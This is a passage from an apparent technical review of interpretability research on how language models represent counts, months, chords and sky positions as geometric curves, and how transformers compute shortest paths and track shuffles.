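Before they studied the curve, the researchers used a dictionary, a second network trained to rewrite Haiku's activations as sums of a few directions chosen from a list of 10 million. Each direction is a feature, and most features are inactive on any given token. Ten features followed the character count. For example, one is active from roughly 35 to 55 characters and another from roughly 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the count grows. Two or three of the ten are active at a time, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. When the researchers rebuilt the activations from these ten features alone, they got almost the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature.

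### Building the count and finding the end of the line

Attention heads in the first two layers produce most of the count, starting with an estimate based on the number of tokens. One first-layer head attends to the previous newline for about four tokens, during which it favors counts of 5 to 20 characters. It then spreads its attention over recent tokens. When it no longer attends to the newline at all, the line must be about eight tokens long, so the head defaults to an estimate of 40 characters and adjusts it if the tokens are longer or shorter than average. Other heads shift their attention away from the newline at different points in the line. Each first-layer head moves the activations almost along a straight ray, and these movements combine to form a curve. Five of these heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from both layers reach 0.97.

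Similar heads record the width of each finished line at its newline token. The model then has to compare this width, $k$, with the current count, $i$. A simplified version with both numbers on a circle shows how an attention head can do it. Let the angle be $w$ times the number, and let the head turn the count by an extra angle $w\varepsilon$ before taking the dot product. As with rotary encodings, the score depends only on the difference between the two numbers. It is

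$$\cos\big(w(k-i-\varepsilon)\big),$$

which is largest when $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the width of the line. Unlike the rotations in rotary encodings, this one is in learned weights. If the model stored each number on a line instead, the score would be proportional to $i \times k$. That product keeps growing as the count grows and has no peak at any particular gap.

Haiku's curves have more dimensions than a circle, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do much the same thing and called them boundary heads. In the residual stream, the directions for count and width are most similar when the two numbers are equal, with a cosine similarity of about 0.25. After a boundary head's query and key matrices transform them, the directions are most similar when the count is slightly below the width, with a similarity close to 1. A randomly chosen head from the same layer showed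 almost no pattern.

A single boundary head gives about the same output with 5 characters left as with 17. After finding the first such head, the researchers predicted from the geometry that there had to be others, and then found them. The heads have different offsets, so their outputs change fastest over different distances. The sum of three heads' outputs separates all the distances that matter.

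In the last step, the model compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. Near the end of the model, the two vary in almost perpendicular subspaces, and neither curve bends much, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. The researchers computed such a boundary from average activations and tested it on real text. Given one place where a newline came next and one where it did not, the boundary ranked them correctly 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from Haiku's guesses about the next word. The researchers think words made of several tokens need another mechanism, which they did not find.

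### Why the curve ripples

A model that counts characters needs similar activations for neighbouring counts and unrelated activations for distant ones. This would be easy with 150 dimensions, but with six, the curve through the activations has to bend back and forth, and some distant counts end up with more similar activations than counts a moderate distance apart.

Twelve points on a clock are enough to show this. Suppose that each hour should have a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.5 to its two neighbours and 0 to all other hours. For hours that are $d$ apart, this pattern is a sum of waves:

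$$\tfrac{1}{12}\big[2 + 3.73\cos(30°d) + 3\cos(60°d) + 2\cos(90°d) + \cos(120°d) + 0.27\cos(150°d)\big].$$

The constant takes up one dimension and each wave takes two, so the full pattern needs eleven. The best approximation in five dimensions keeps the constant and the two largest waves, which are also the slowest. After rescaling so that each hour again has a similarity of 1 to itself, we get:

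| Hours apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In five dimensions | 1 | 0.77 | 0.27 | −0.11 | −0.16 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

A sharp peak needs fast waves. Without them, the peak is wider and the similarity swings below zero and back up, an effect engineers call ringing. Gurnee and colleagues saw this ringing in the similarities between Haiku's activations for different counts. The false matches do little harm in the boundary heads, because attention strongly favours the highest score when it turns scores into weights.

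Ringing doesn't require a model to use Fourier waves. The researchers simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, each attracted to its nearest neighbours in the sequence and repelled by the rest, and these points settled into a rippled curve too. But the boundary heads rely on a single matrix being able to slide the whole curve along itself, and most rippled curves don't allow this. A curve made of Fourier waves does, because shifting a wave is a rotation. Haiku's curve is close to a curve of this kind. Fourier waves explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components, which are the best possible choice. The fit can't be perfect, because the model represents large counts more coarsely than small ones.

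### Changing the count by hand

To test whether Haiku uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the curve's subspace from the activations in one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where a newline came next and hardly changed elsewhere. Removing random directions did not have this effect.

They also changed the count directly. In the aluminum prompt, they subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for another count, in three neighbouring layers at the last two tokens. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they made the swap only within the six dimensions. A similar swap in the two-dimensional subspace for the number of characters remaining also worked.

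The most original test used what the researchers call visual illusions. They noticed that some of the heads that attend to the previous newline also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list changes to source code. So they inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads divided their attention between the newline and the "@@", and the model no longer predicted a line break. The researchers tried 180 two-character strings in the same place, and most lowered the probability of a newline only moderately. The few that lowered it sharply were mostly code or delimiters, and strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to lower it more. This is good evidence for the account of the heads, because the account predicted a mistake that nobody would expect from the task itself.

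### What each description costs

The features and the curve describe the same activations, but the description with features is longer. To describe a boundary head with features, an analyst has to state how strongly each count feature interacts with each width feature, which takes 100 numbers per head if there are ten of each. The description with curves takes two curves and one offset per head. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra length a complexity tax. The list of features is accurate, but it is a needlessly complicated way to understand the computation.

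The advantage of features is that an analyst can find them without knowing what to look for. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to work out the mechanism using only probes and patching, and made little progress. They had not thought to treat the line width and the character count as separate quantities, so they trained probes on mixtures that the model does not represent cleanly. They also did not expect the width to appear only at newline tokens, and they began with probes for a single direction. A failed probe may therefore mean that the analyst chose the wrong quantity or the wrong token.

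Dozens of features seemed related to newlines, but their roles became clear only when the researchers tested them on text wrapped at known widths. Automatic labelling does not yet solve this problem. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated much of the analysis on open models and found similar features for ranges of counts, but the automatically generated descriptions often failed to identify what those features did.

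Finding the curve was harder to automate, because averaging activations by character count requires knowing beforehand that character count matters. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tried to recover curves from features alone. They recorded which features in a dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B tended to be active together and which tended not to be, after allowing for how often each was active. Some of the resulting groups matched curves they already knew about, such as those for temperature and colour. Another group traced a curve they had not looked for, which represents the degree of measurement error in scientific text. Comparing the features' directions did not work, because features that cover different parts of one curve need not point in similar directions.

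Bhalla and colleagues call their method a workaround. In the dictionaries they studied, each curve was spread over many more features than it had dimensions, and some features had mixed roles. Among the features for years, some responded to the last digit and others to the decade. The curve for Haiku's character count was tidier, since dictionaries of three sizes divided it into similar ranges.

Knowing a mechanism can also help researchers find unexpected uses of it. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for sentences of a given length and found three attention heads that track how much of the sentence remains. As in Haiku, the current position and the target length lie on matching rippled curves, and the heads cover overlapping distances. The researchers then searched ordinary text for the same signal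 from these heads and found it near the ends of tweets, cells in text tables and DNA sequences that followed others of the same length.

The DNA example led Dunefsky and colleagues to run another experiment, in which the model read two random strings of equal length and then a third. When they replaced the activations at the ends of the first two strings with those from shorter strings, the model predicted that the third would be shorter too. For most of the other examples, they found only the signal, which doesn't show that the model's output depends on it.

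### Whether the helix belongs to the model

A description can also be too simple. "Helix" is a convenient name for the curve in its first three components, and researchers have since treated a perfect helix as the ideal shape for the model's activations. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested this idealisation in Llama-3.1-8B by asking whether training a model's activations towards an ideal shape, without showing the model the right answers, could improve its behaviour.

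They fitted a helix to the activations in layer 5, using one probe for the count and two for its sine and cosine. The helix had a period of 155 characters, so it makes just under one turn in a line of 150. For counts from 20 to 150, the helix explained 69% of the variance across individual tokens. For counts from 20 to 300, it explained only 18%, because the ideal helix begins a second turn and the activations do not follow it, at least in the three dimensions the probes define.

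Todd and colleagues then trained a small set of extra weights to move the activations closer to the ideal helix. They did the same for questions such as "What month is four months after June?", with the ideal shapes being circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, the waves that Feucht and colleagues had found in this model. For comparison, they also trained the model on correct outputs and on several other internal targets. For line breaks, the table gives the average distance between the predicted break and the correct one:

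| Training target | Months: accuracy | Line breaks: error in characters |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36.3% | 13.5 |
| Correct outputs | 71.9% | 4.6 |
| Ideal circles or helix | 73.3% | 7.3 |
| The model's own average positions, spread further apart | 61.9% | 9.0 |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 60.5% | 8.4 |
| The number itself | 45.9% | 7.9 |
| Ideal shape in random directions | 28.4% | 10.6 |

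On the task involving months, the ideal circles were clearly better than the other internal targets. On line breaks, the helix was only slightly better than training a probe to read the count as a plain number, so most of the benefit came from a more accurate count rather than from the helix's shape.

The interventions also give the helix little support. At a width of 150, removing the three largest principal components from layer 5 raised the error from 7.6 characters to 22.5. Removing the three helix probe directions instead had little effect at widths up to 150 but did more harm on longer lines. When Todd and colleagues copied the improved values along the helix directions from the retrained model into the original, the average error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9. The retraining had therefore changed something else that mattered. The same was true for months, where copying the improved circles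 raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

Llama may still use its counting curve despite these results, because removing a probe's direction can leave most of the curve in place. That direction best predicts a quantity, but the activations may vary more in other directions. The three principal components, which the model clearly needs, provide a better test of the curve's shape. Training the activations towards an ideal helix in those directions left the error almost unchanged at 13.2, whereas training them towards the model's own averages, spread further apart, lowered it to 9.6. The irregular curve therefore seems to describe what the model uses better than the ideal helix does.

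The period is also suspect, because it may come from the line width of the text rather than from the models. T-Tech fitted rotations to three modern models from different companies and got periods of 154.7, 154.2 and 155.1 characters. The models had different designs and training data, but T-Tech had wrapped all the text at 150 characters. Todd and colleagues used the same width to fit their helix.

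Principal component analysis can produce such a result by itself. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses neuroscience work by Shinn, who showed that the method finds waves in smooth data even when nothing in the data oscillates. The slowest waves usually come first, and their length depends on the range of the data. So a plot with about one turn over the chosen range may show little more than that neighbouring counts have similar activations.

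The evidence from Haiku is stronger because it doesn't depend on the curve being a helix. The swaps used the model's own averages, and the heads that slide one curve along another are in its weights. Nobody has shown that Llama-3.1-8B has such heads for line breaks, and its curve is flatter than Haiku's, with about 97% of the variance in three components. Refitting the helix to text wrapped at 100 characters would be an easy way to test where the period comes from. If the period stayed near 155, it would probably come from the model, but if it fell to about 100, it would reflect the analysts' choice of text.

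## Predicting the geometry from symmetries in the data

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) uses counts of how often pairs of words appear near each other in text to derive the shape that the words should form in a model's activations. Interpreters usually start with the activations, find a circle or a curve, and then ask what produced it. Where the derivation works, an interpreter can tell which mathematics they need before looking at any activations.

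The derivation applies to word embeddings, which are much simpler than language models. A method such as word2vec gives each word one fixed vector and learns only from which words occur near which others. For words $i$ and $j$, let $r$ be the number of times they occur together, divided by the number we would expect by chance. The pair then gets the score

$$M_{ij} = 2\,\frac{r-1}{r+1}.$$

Words that occur together only as often as chance predicts score 0, words that do so three times as often as that score 1, and words that never do score −2. Karkada and others showed in earlier work that word2vec, to a good approximation, learns vectors whose dot products match these scores, so the table of scores determines the geometry.

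### Twelve months

Suppose that the score for two months depends only on the gap between them, counted the short way round the year. January and February then have the same score as June and July, or December and January. In a 12-by-12 table of scores, each diagonal repeats a single number, and a diagonal that runs off the right-hand edge continues from the left. Let the scores be:

| Months apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 to 6 |
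|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

Now take the wave whose value in month $m$ is $\cos(30°m)$, multiply it entry by entry with the row for month $m$, and add the products. The months $d$ before and $d$ after have the same score, and the wave's values there add up to

$$\cos(30°(m+d)) + \cos(30°(m-d)) = 2\cos(30°d)\cos(30°m).$$

Every such pair contributes a multiple of $\cos(30°m)$, so the total is

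$$\big[0.8 + 2(0.4\cos 30° + 0.2\cos 60° + 0.1\cos 90°)\big]\cos(30°m) = 1.69\cos(30°m).$$

The table has changed the size of the wave but not its pattern. A list of numbers that a matrix only rescales is an eigenvector, and the factor (here 1.69) is its eigenvalue. The same calculation works for sines and for every other frequency, whatever the scores are, provided that they depend only on the gap. For these scores the eigenvalues are:

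| Frequency | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 1.69 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

To build vectors with the right dot products, we use each eigenvector as a coordinate, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. From frequency 1 to 5, the cosine and the sine share an eigenvalue $\lambda_k$, so together they put month $m$ on a circle:

$$\sqrt{\lambda_k/6}\;\big(\cos(30°km),\ \sin(30°km)\big).$$

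The largest circle, with a radius of 0.53, goes round once a year, so a plot of the first two principal components shows the months in a ring, in calendar order. The next circle, with a radius of 0.37, goes round twice a year. Adding one of its coordinates as a third dimension bends the ring into a saddle, which researchers compare to a Pringle.

Real text comes close to this symmetry. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, counted pairs of months in 17 million words of Wikipedia. Perfect symmetry would make the two eigenvalues for each frequency equal. They were 2.17 and 1.59 for frequency 1, and 0.88 and 0.76 for frequency 2. The predicted and measured positions of the months had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the months. They first removed most occurrences of "may", which is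 usually a verb. Without that step, the average similarity was 0.90.

The 0.96 measures how closely the months obey the symmetry, not whether a trained network follows the theory. Storan and colleagues computed both the measured positions and the average score for each gap directly from the same table of scores, so a theorem guarantees perfect agreement if the symmetry is exact. To test the theory on a trained network, Karkada and colleagues compared their predicted curves with activations in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, and found similar shapes for months and for years.

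Years do not wrap round, so the calculation changes at the ends of the range. If scores fall exponentially with the gap between years, the components are still waves, but they don't complete a whole number of cycles. The slowest completes between half a cycle and one cycle over the range, however many years the analyst includes. This adds to the doubts about the period of roughly 155 characters that several models seemed to share when T-Tech wrapped all its text at 150 characters.

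The waves also explain why a linear probe can read a year from a curve. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and each faster wave improves the approximation. The theory fits less well where the symmetry fails. For example, the measured curve has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers at unusual length.

### A circle without the months' own counts

Karkada and colleagues then removed the data that the derivation relies on. In a table of co-occurrence scores for 25,000 words, they set the score of every pair of months to zero, as if months occurred together only as often as chance predicts. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months on a circle in the right order, and their dot products came close to the original scores. The paper describes this change as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. Removing those sentences would actually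 lower the scores to −2, but the explanation for the result covers both cases.

This happens because many other words also depend on the season. "Ski" occurs near "December" more often than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. If $N$ words vary with the time of year, all of them contribute to the seasonal waves, whose eigenvalues grow in proportion to $N$. Changing the table's 144 entries for pairs of months can shift an eigenvalue only by a limited amount, however large $N$ is, so with enough seasonal words the leading waves hardly change. An embedding with far fewer dimensions than words keeps mainly these leading waves, so it fills in the missing scores from the rest of the vocabulary.

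A smaller experiment supports this account. The table contained only the months and ten strongly seasonal words, with the scores between months still at zero, and the months again formed a circle. When the researchers replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in the wrong order. So an interpreter who checks only the words of interest can miss a symmetry that the model could learn from other words.

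### Bach's chords

In the calculation for months, the essential fact was that shifting a wave mixes it only with the other wave of the same frequency. Storan and colleagues prove the corresponding result for any finite group, using irreps, the group representations that cannot split into smaller ones. Suppose that each word corresponds to one group element, and that the score for $g$ and $h$ depends only on $g^{-1}h$, the move that leads from one to the other. Write $C$ for this dependence. Because $\rho(gk) = \rho(g)\rho(k)$,

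$$\sum_h C(g^{-1}h)\,\rho(h) = \rho(g)\sum_k C(k)\,\rho(k).$$

The sum on the right is the same matrix for every word. The table of scores therefore mixes only entries of the same irrep, and in a suitable basis those entries are the table's eigenvectors. Each eigenvalue from an irrep of dimension $d$ occurs at least $d$ times, so the number of times each eigenvalue repeats is a clue to the symmetry.

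To test a group in which order matters, they used the 24 major and minor triads, which are three-note chords. If we number the twelve notes from 0 for C to 11 for B, C major is 0, 4, 7. Transposition adds the same number to every note, modulo 12. Inversion replaces each note $x$ with $-x$ modulo 12, which turns C major into 0, 8, 5, or F minor. Raising C major by two semitones and then inverting it gives E♭ minor, but inverting it first and then raising it gives G minor. These moves and their combinations form a group of 24 elements, and for any two triads, exactly one element takes the first to the second.

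The chords came from 371 Bach chorales. For each candidate symmetry, Storan and colleagues averaged the scores that the symmetry treats as equal, and measured how much of the variance in the table those averages explained:

| Assumed symmetry | Free numbers | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Transposition only | 26 | 0.830 |
| Transposition and inversion | 19 | 0.822 |
| One circle that alternates major and minor chords evenly | 13 | 0.699 |
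| One circle with each minor chord on top of its relative major | 7 | 0.632 |

None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords reached 0.822. Adding inversion to transposition requires seven fewer numbers and explains almost as much, which suggests that the symmetry is real. But transposition alone, which needs only ordinary waves, already explains as much. Inversion adds the prediction that the major chords and the minor chords lie on interleaved circles of equal radius.

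That prediction held, with an average cosine of 0.98 in the leading plane, compared with 0.40 for shuffled chords. Agreement fell to 0.94 and 0.80 in the next two planes. The leading plane has frequency 5, so each semitone turns a chord by 150°. A fifth is seven semitones, so it turns a chord by 1,050°, which is 30° short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart are therefore neighbours, and the plane shows the circle of fifths. As with the months, the agreement follows from the theorem once the symmetry holds.

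The same arrangement appeared in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, with a cosine of 0.91. The researchers chose the layer where the pattern was strong and estimated the averages from the model's activations, so the result shows that the activations share the symmetry, not that the activations can be predicted from the chorales.

For another family of words, an interpreter could proceed in the same way:

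1. Build the table of scores from text like the model's training data.
2. Propose a symmetry and average the scores that it treats as equal.
3. Compare the fit with shuffled labels and with rival symmetries.
4. Apply the group Fourier transform to the averages. The irreps with the largest eigenvalues should appear in the leading principal components.

### The night sky

Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) began without a theory in *Sky sphere representation in language models*. They gave seven open models the names of 188 stars, constellations and other objects, in prompts such as "in star atlases X lies close to". They then predicted each object's position in the sky from its activations, using a linear fit to the other objects. The fit clearly worked in six of the seven models, and the median error in the better models was between 12° and 21°. They also tested whether the models used a flat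 star chart, which would have a seam where neighbouring objects end up on opposite edges. They found no sign of a seam in the leading components. They concluded that the objects lie on a sphere, and asked whether word co-occurrence could explain it.

If the score for two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky, rotating the whole sky doesn't change the score. The irreps of these rotations are patterns called spherical harmonics, which assign a number to every point on a sphere and are the counterpart of waves on a circle. The three patterns of degree 1 are a point's coordinates along three perpendicular axes, such as its height above the plane of the equator. Degree 2 has five patterns, including one that is high at both poles and low around the equator. Degree 3 has seven, and patterns of higher degree vary over shorter distances. Rotating the sphere turns any pattern into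 a mixture of patterns of the same degree.

Plotting the three patterns of degree 1 against one another simply gives back the sphere. The patterns of degree 2 add something different, as the similarity between two objects shows. At an angle of $\theta$, degree 1 contributes an amount proportional to $\cos\theta$, and degree 2 an amount proportional to $(3\cos^2\theta - 1)/2$:

| Angle between objects | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° |
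|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 |
| Degree 2 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

For objects spread across the sky, the theory predicts blocks of three, five and seven components, which correspond to spherical harmonics of degrees 1, 2 and 3. The patterns that vary most slowly across the sky usually come first. Two objects on opposite sides of the sky have opposite values in the degree 1 components and identical values in the degree 2 components.

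Storan and colleagues looked for these blocks in the activations that the earlier study had released. In Mistral Large 2, the first four components were mostly of degree 1, the next four were of degree 2, and then degree 3 appeared. The first block has one extra component because a direction that separates stars from constellations overlaps with it. The agreement between predicted and measured positions was 0.92 for degree 1 and 0.73 for degree 2, compared with 0.12 and 0.17 for shuffled objects. Five of the seven models had a similar order. Mixtral-8x22B was borderline, and gpt-oss-120b had no clear order.

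The first study could not have found the higher blocks by its linear fit, because the three coordinates it fitted are exactly the patterns of degree 1. A reader who knew about spherical harmonics knew where to look for the rest. The first study's description of the objects as a sphere was incomplete but not wrong. The higher patterns bend the sphere through extra dimensions, just as the second wave bends the ring of months into a saddle, but a bent sphere is still a closed surface on which nearby objects are neighbours. Storan and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that the objects do not form a sphere.

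This is evidence that interpreters can miss structure when they know too little mathematics, but not that they need new mathematics. Spherical harmonics are standard in physics, and one theory of irreps covers the months, the chords and the stars. Someone who knew only its simplest case, waves on a circle, would have had to treat the geometry of the stars as a separate discovery.

It is less certain that the pattern comes from text. Storan and colleagues screened 24 old astronomy books and kept the four in which objects close together in the sky tended to occur together in the text. For the 39 objects that these books mention often enough, agreement between predicted and measured positions averaged only 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. Some agreement was expected because the researchers chose the books for a closely related property. In the Wikipedia sample, objects close together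 in the sky did not tend to occur together, partly because names such as Algol and Peacock usually mean something else there. Simulated books of this size with perfect symmetry gave similar agreement, and would need to be 32 to 64 times as long to match Mistral's 0.92. Too little text could therefore explain the low figure, but the simulations cannot show that the models' training data have the symmetry.

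The sphere also depends on the prompt. It almost disappeared from the leading components with general prompts such as "the temperature of X is". The theorem does not cover this change because it concerns fixed word embeddings, which are the same for every prompt. It also does not cover a simpler example from Karkada and colleagues. In Gemma, the month of May lies off the circle when the prompt is just "May", but moves towards it through the layers when the prompt mentions months.

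### From a shape to an algorithm

When asked directly for coordinates, gpt-oss-120b placed more than 70% of the tested objects within 1° of their true position, although its activations had no clear sphere. Other models were about as accurate, whereas the positions Berdnikov and Liokumovich read from the sphere were off by 12° to 21°. The models must therefore be able to produce coordinates without relying on the leading components alone, and the study does not establish what the sphere is for.

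The symmetry of the calendar predicts that Llama-3.1-8B represents the twelve months in a circle, but Feucht and colleagues found that the model does not add months by rotating around it.

Even the waves are less specific to language than they look. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives a similar link between principal components and Fourier waves for physical systems that look the same from every point of a grid. According to *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), smooth data can produce waves even when nothing in the data oscillates, and these waves also come slowest first. Karkada and colleagues predict the same order for embeddings, so finding slow waves first is poor evidence for any particular account of a model. The relative sizes of the waves are a better test, because they depend on the measured scores. The theory predicts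 absolute sizes less well, because its simplest form assumes that no eigenvalue is negative, and about half of the eigenvalues in real text are negative.

A circle of points also doesn't establish whether the points lie on a continuous curve or are distinct features arranged to look like one. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) draws this distinction and classifies its own circle of months as distinct features. The theory predicts where the twelve months go, which is consistent with either interpretation.

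Most families of words have no obvious symmetry, as Storan and colleagues acknowledge, but their co-occurrence table may still have structure that mathematics can exploit. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Representations Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* starts from the observation that words closer together in a tree of categories occur together more often. It proves that, under mild conditions on how the co-occurrence scores fall with distance in the tree, the leading eigenvectors separate the broad branches first and then progressively finer ones. An interpreter studying such words should therefore expect a series of splits and look for those before looking for circles.

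## Recognising algorithms that need other mathematics

Waves and group representations suit tasks with a symmetry. Finding the shortest route through an arbitrary graph usually has no symmetry, and neither does guessing the hidden state behind a stream of symbols. Tracking a long series of shuffles does involve a group, but the group's irreducible representations don't explain how a network tracks a hundred shuffles in a dozen layers. Researchers have proposed accounts of how transformers do all three tasks.

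### Shortest paths from a spectrum

A programmer would find a shortest path by breadth-first search, marking the neighbours of the starting node, then their neighbours, and so on until reaching the target. Each round depends on the result of the previous one, which is hard for a network with only a few layers. Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Journey*, trained two-layer transformers on graphs of three to ten nodes. The input listed a graph's edges in random order, with a marker token after each edge, and the network wrote out the path node by node. It reached 99.42% accuracy on graphs it had never seen. One-layer networks could not learn the task.

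Cohen and colleagues found no sign of a step-by-step search. They propose that the first layer maps edges that are close in the graph to nearby points in a space, and that the second layer repeatedly picks the edge nearest to the target. They describe this space using the line graph, which has one node for every edge of the original graph and connects two nodes if their edges share an endpoint.

Take five nodes with the edges 1–2, 2–3, 2–4, 3–4 and 4–5. In the line graph, 1–2 is connected to 2–3 and 2–4, because all three meet at node 2. The Laplacian of the line graph is a matrix with each edge's number of connections on the diagonal and −1 for each connected pair. With the edges in the order above, it is

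$$L=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&-1&0&0\\-1&3&-1&-1&0\\-1&-1&4&-1&-1\\0&-1&-1&3&-1\\0&0&-1&-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

If we give each edge a number $v_i$, then $v^\top L v$ is the sum of $(v_i-v_j)^2$ over all connected pairs. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues therefore give similar numbers to edges that touch. The smallest eigenvalue is always zero and its eigenvector is constant, so the first useful one is the next, called the Fiedler vector. Cohen and colleagues use a normalised Laplacian, which divides each entry by the square roots of the two edges' numbers of connections so that busy edges don't dominate. Its Fiedler vector for this graph is:

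| Edge | 1–2 | 2–3 | 2–4 | 3–4 | 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0 | −0.39 | −0.59 |

To get from node 1 to node 5, we have to start with edge 1–2. At node 2, we measure the distance from each available edge to 4–5, the only edge that touches the target. The distances are 1.17 for going back along 1–2, 0.98 for 2–3 and 0.59 for 2–4, so we go to node 4 and then to node 5. This avoids the detour through node 3 without counting any steps.

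Cohen and colleagues call this procedure Spectral Line Navigation, and know of no earlier algorithm that uses the line graph's Laplacian in this way. Run as an ordinary program, it found the shortest path in 99.32% of test cases. The Fiedler vector was enough for about 80% of the graphs, and the others needed more eigenvectors. The researchers seem to have added eigenvectors for each graph until the procedure found the right path. A network isn't given the right path to check against, so the close match between the program's 99.32% and the network's 99.42% is less impressive than it looks. It would be stronger evidence if the program and the network failed on the same graphs.

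Evidence from inside the network suggests that it follows this procedure. In the second layer, some heads attend to edges that touch the current node and others to edges that touch the target, as the procedure requires. In the four-head network, distances between edges in the first layer's output correlated at 0.92 with distances in the spectral space. But edges a few steps apart are usually close in the spectral space too, so a network that stored rough step counts might show a similar correlation. The network also can't compute the exact spectrum in a single run, because an edge's marker can't attend to edges listed later. The researchers averaged over 100 random reorderings of the edges to get around this.

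A ten-node graph can have 45 edges, so the researchers predicted in advance that networks with fewer than 45 dimensions in the residual stream would fail. A network with 64 dimensions learned the task, while one with 32 learned it only when the graphs had at most 25 edges. However, any method that stores separate information about every edge would probably need a similar number of dimensions. The obvious test would be to move an edge's embedding closer to the target's and see whether the network changes its route, but nobody has done this.

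### A hundred shuffles in a few layers

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained Pythia-160M, a small language model with 12 layers, to track shuffled objects. It learned to give the arrangement after every step in sequences of 100 shuffles, for three objects and for five. The textbook method is to apply each shuffle to the current arrangement, but a transformer that used one layer per shuffle would need 100 layers to do this.

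Fewer layers are enough because composition is associative. The network can combine shuffles 7 and 8 before it knows the result of the first six. Let $P_\ell(t)$ be the product stored at token $t$ after layer $\ell$, written in the order in which the shuffles happen. Then

$$P_\ell(t) = P_{\ell-1}(t-2^{\ell-1})\;P_{\ell-1}(t).$$

At the eighth token, the first layer combines shuffles 7 and 8. The second layer combines that result with the product of shuffles 5 and 6, which the first layer computed at the sixth token. The third layer then includes the product of shuffles 1 to 4, which the second layer computed at the fourth token. Each layer doubles the number of shuffles covered, so $n$ shuffles take about $\log_2 n$ layers, and 100 shuffles take seven layers.

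Some of the trained models matched this associative algorithm. Others seemed to compute parity first (even or odd, as in the sign irrep). Parity depends only on how many shuffles in the sequence are odd, not on their order, so a network can find it in a fixed number of layers. For three objects, knowing the parity narrows the six possible arrangements to three. The model then finds which is right by combining shuffles in pairs as before.

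To tell these algorithms apart, Li and colleagues changed the first shuffle in a sequence, then restored the original activations at one layer for the first $t$ tokens. If the final token has not yet collected the information in those tokens, restoring them should bring back the original answer. In both kinds of model, the number of tokens they had to restore grew roughly exponentially with depth, as expected from doubling. The parity models also had a middle region where restoring the tokens brought back only part of the answer, with the wrong parity.

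Evidence from probes, attention and errors supported this division. In one parity model for three objects, one attention head attended significantly more to odd shuffles at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, whereas the highest figure for a purely associative model was about 3%. On sequences longer than those in training, the parity models began to get arrangements wrong while still getting their parity right. The associative models began to get both wrong at the same length, but usually stayed accurate on longer sequences than the parity models did. Li and colleagues could also get models to learn the parity method by first training them to predict parity alone.

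They acknowledge that these signatures are necessary for the algorithms but not sufficient. The evidence that information spreads by doubling is good, but the evidence for how a layer multiplies two shuffles is weaker. In the parity models for three objects, the six arrangements formed a triangular prism, with the even arrangements at one end and the odd ones at the other, so that each long edge joined an even arrangement to an odd one. For three objects, every way of matching the even arrangements with the odd ones gives cosets, so these pairs are not evidence of the coset structure that Stander and colleagues found.

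*Sequential Group Composition* explains mathematically why depth matters so much. It first considers a network with one hidden layer that has to combine $k$ elements at once. When the starting weights are tiny, the network learns one irrep at a time. With one-hot inputs and real irreps of dimension $d$, the next to be learned is the one with the largest value of

$$d^{-(k-1)/2}.$$

Small irreps are therefore learned first, and by a wider margin in longer sequences. The sign irrep's advantage over the two-dimensional triangle irrep is a factor of 1.4 for two shuffles and about 23 for ten. This might be related to why some of the language models learned parity first, although those models have a very different design and others learned parity and arrangement together.

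The hidden layer also has to cancel many unwanted products. The paper's construction does so with

$$(k+1)\,2^k\sum_\rho d_\rho^{\,k+1}$$

neurons, where the sum is over all irreps. For shuffles of three objects that means 120 neurons to combine two shuffles, 2,720 for four and about 1.2 million for eight. A recurrent network needs only the 120, because it can reuse them at every step. A deeper network can combine neighbouring pairs, then pairs of pairs, in $\log_2 k$ layers. In both constructions the network still handles each irrep separately, so depth changes the order in which it combines elements rather than the features it uses. But the theory of training covers only the shallow network. The deep solutions are weights that the researchers wrote down by hand, and *Sequential Group Composition* leaves open when transformers would learn the same methods.

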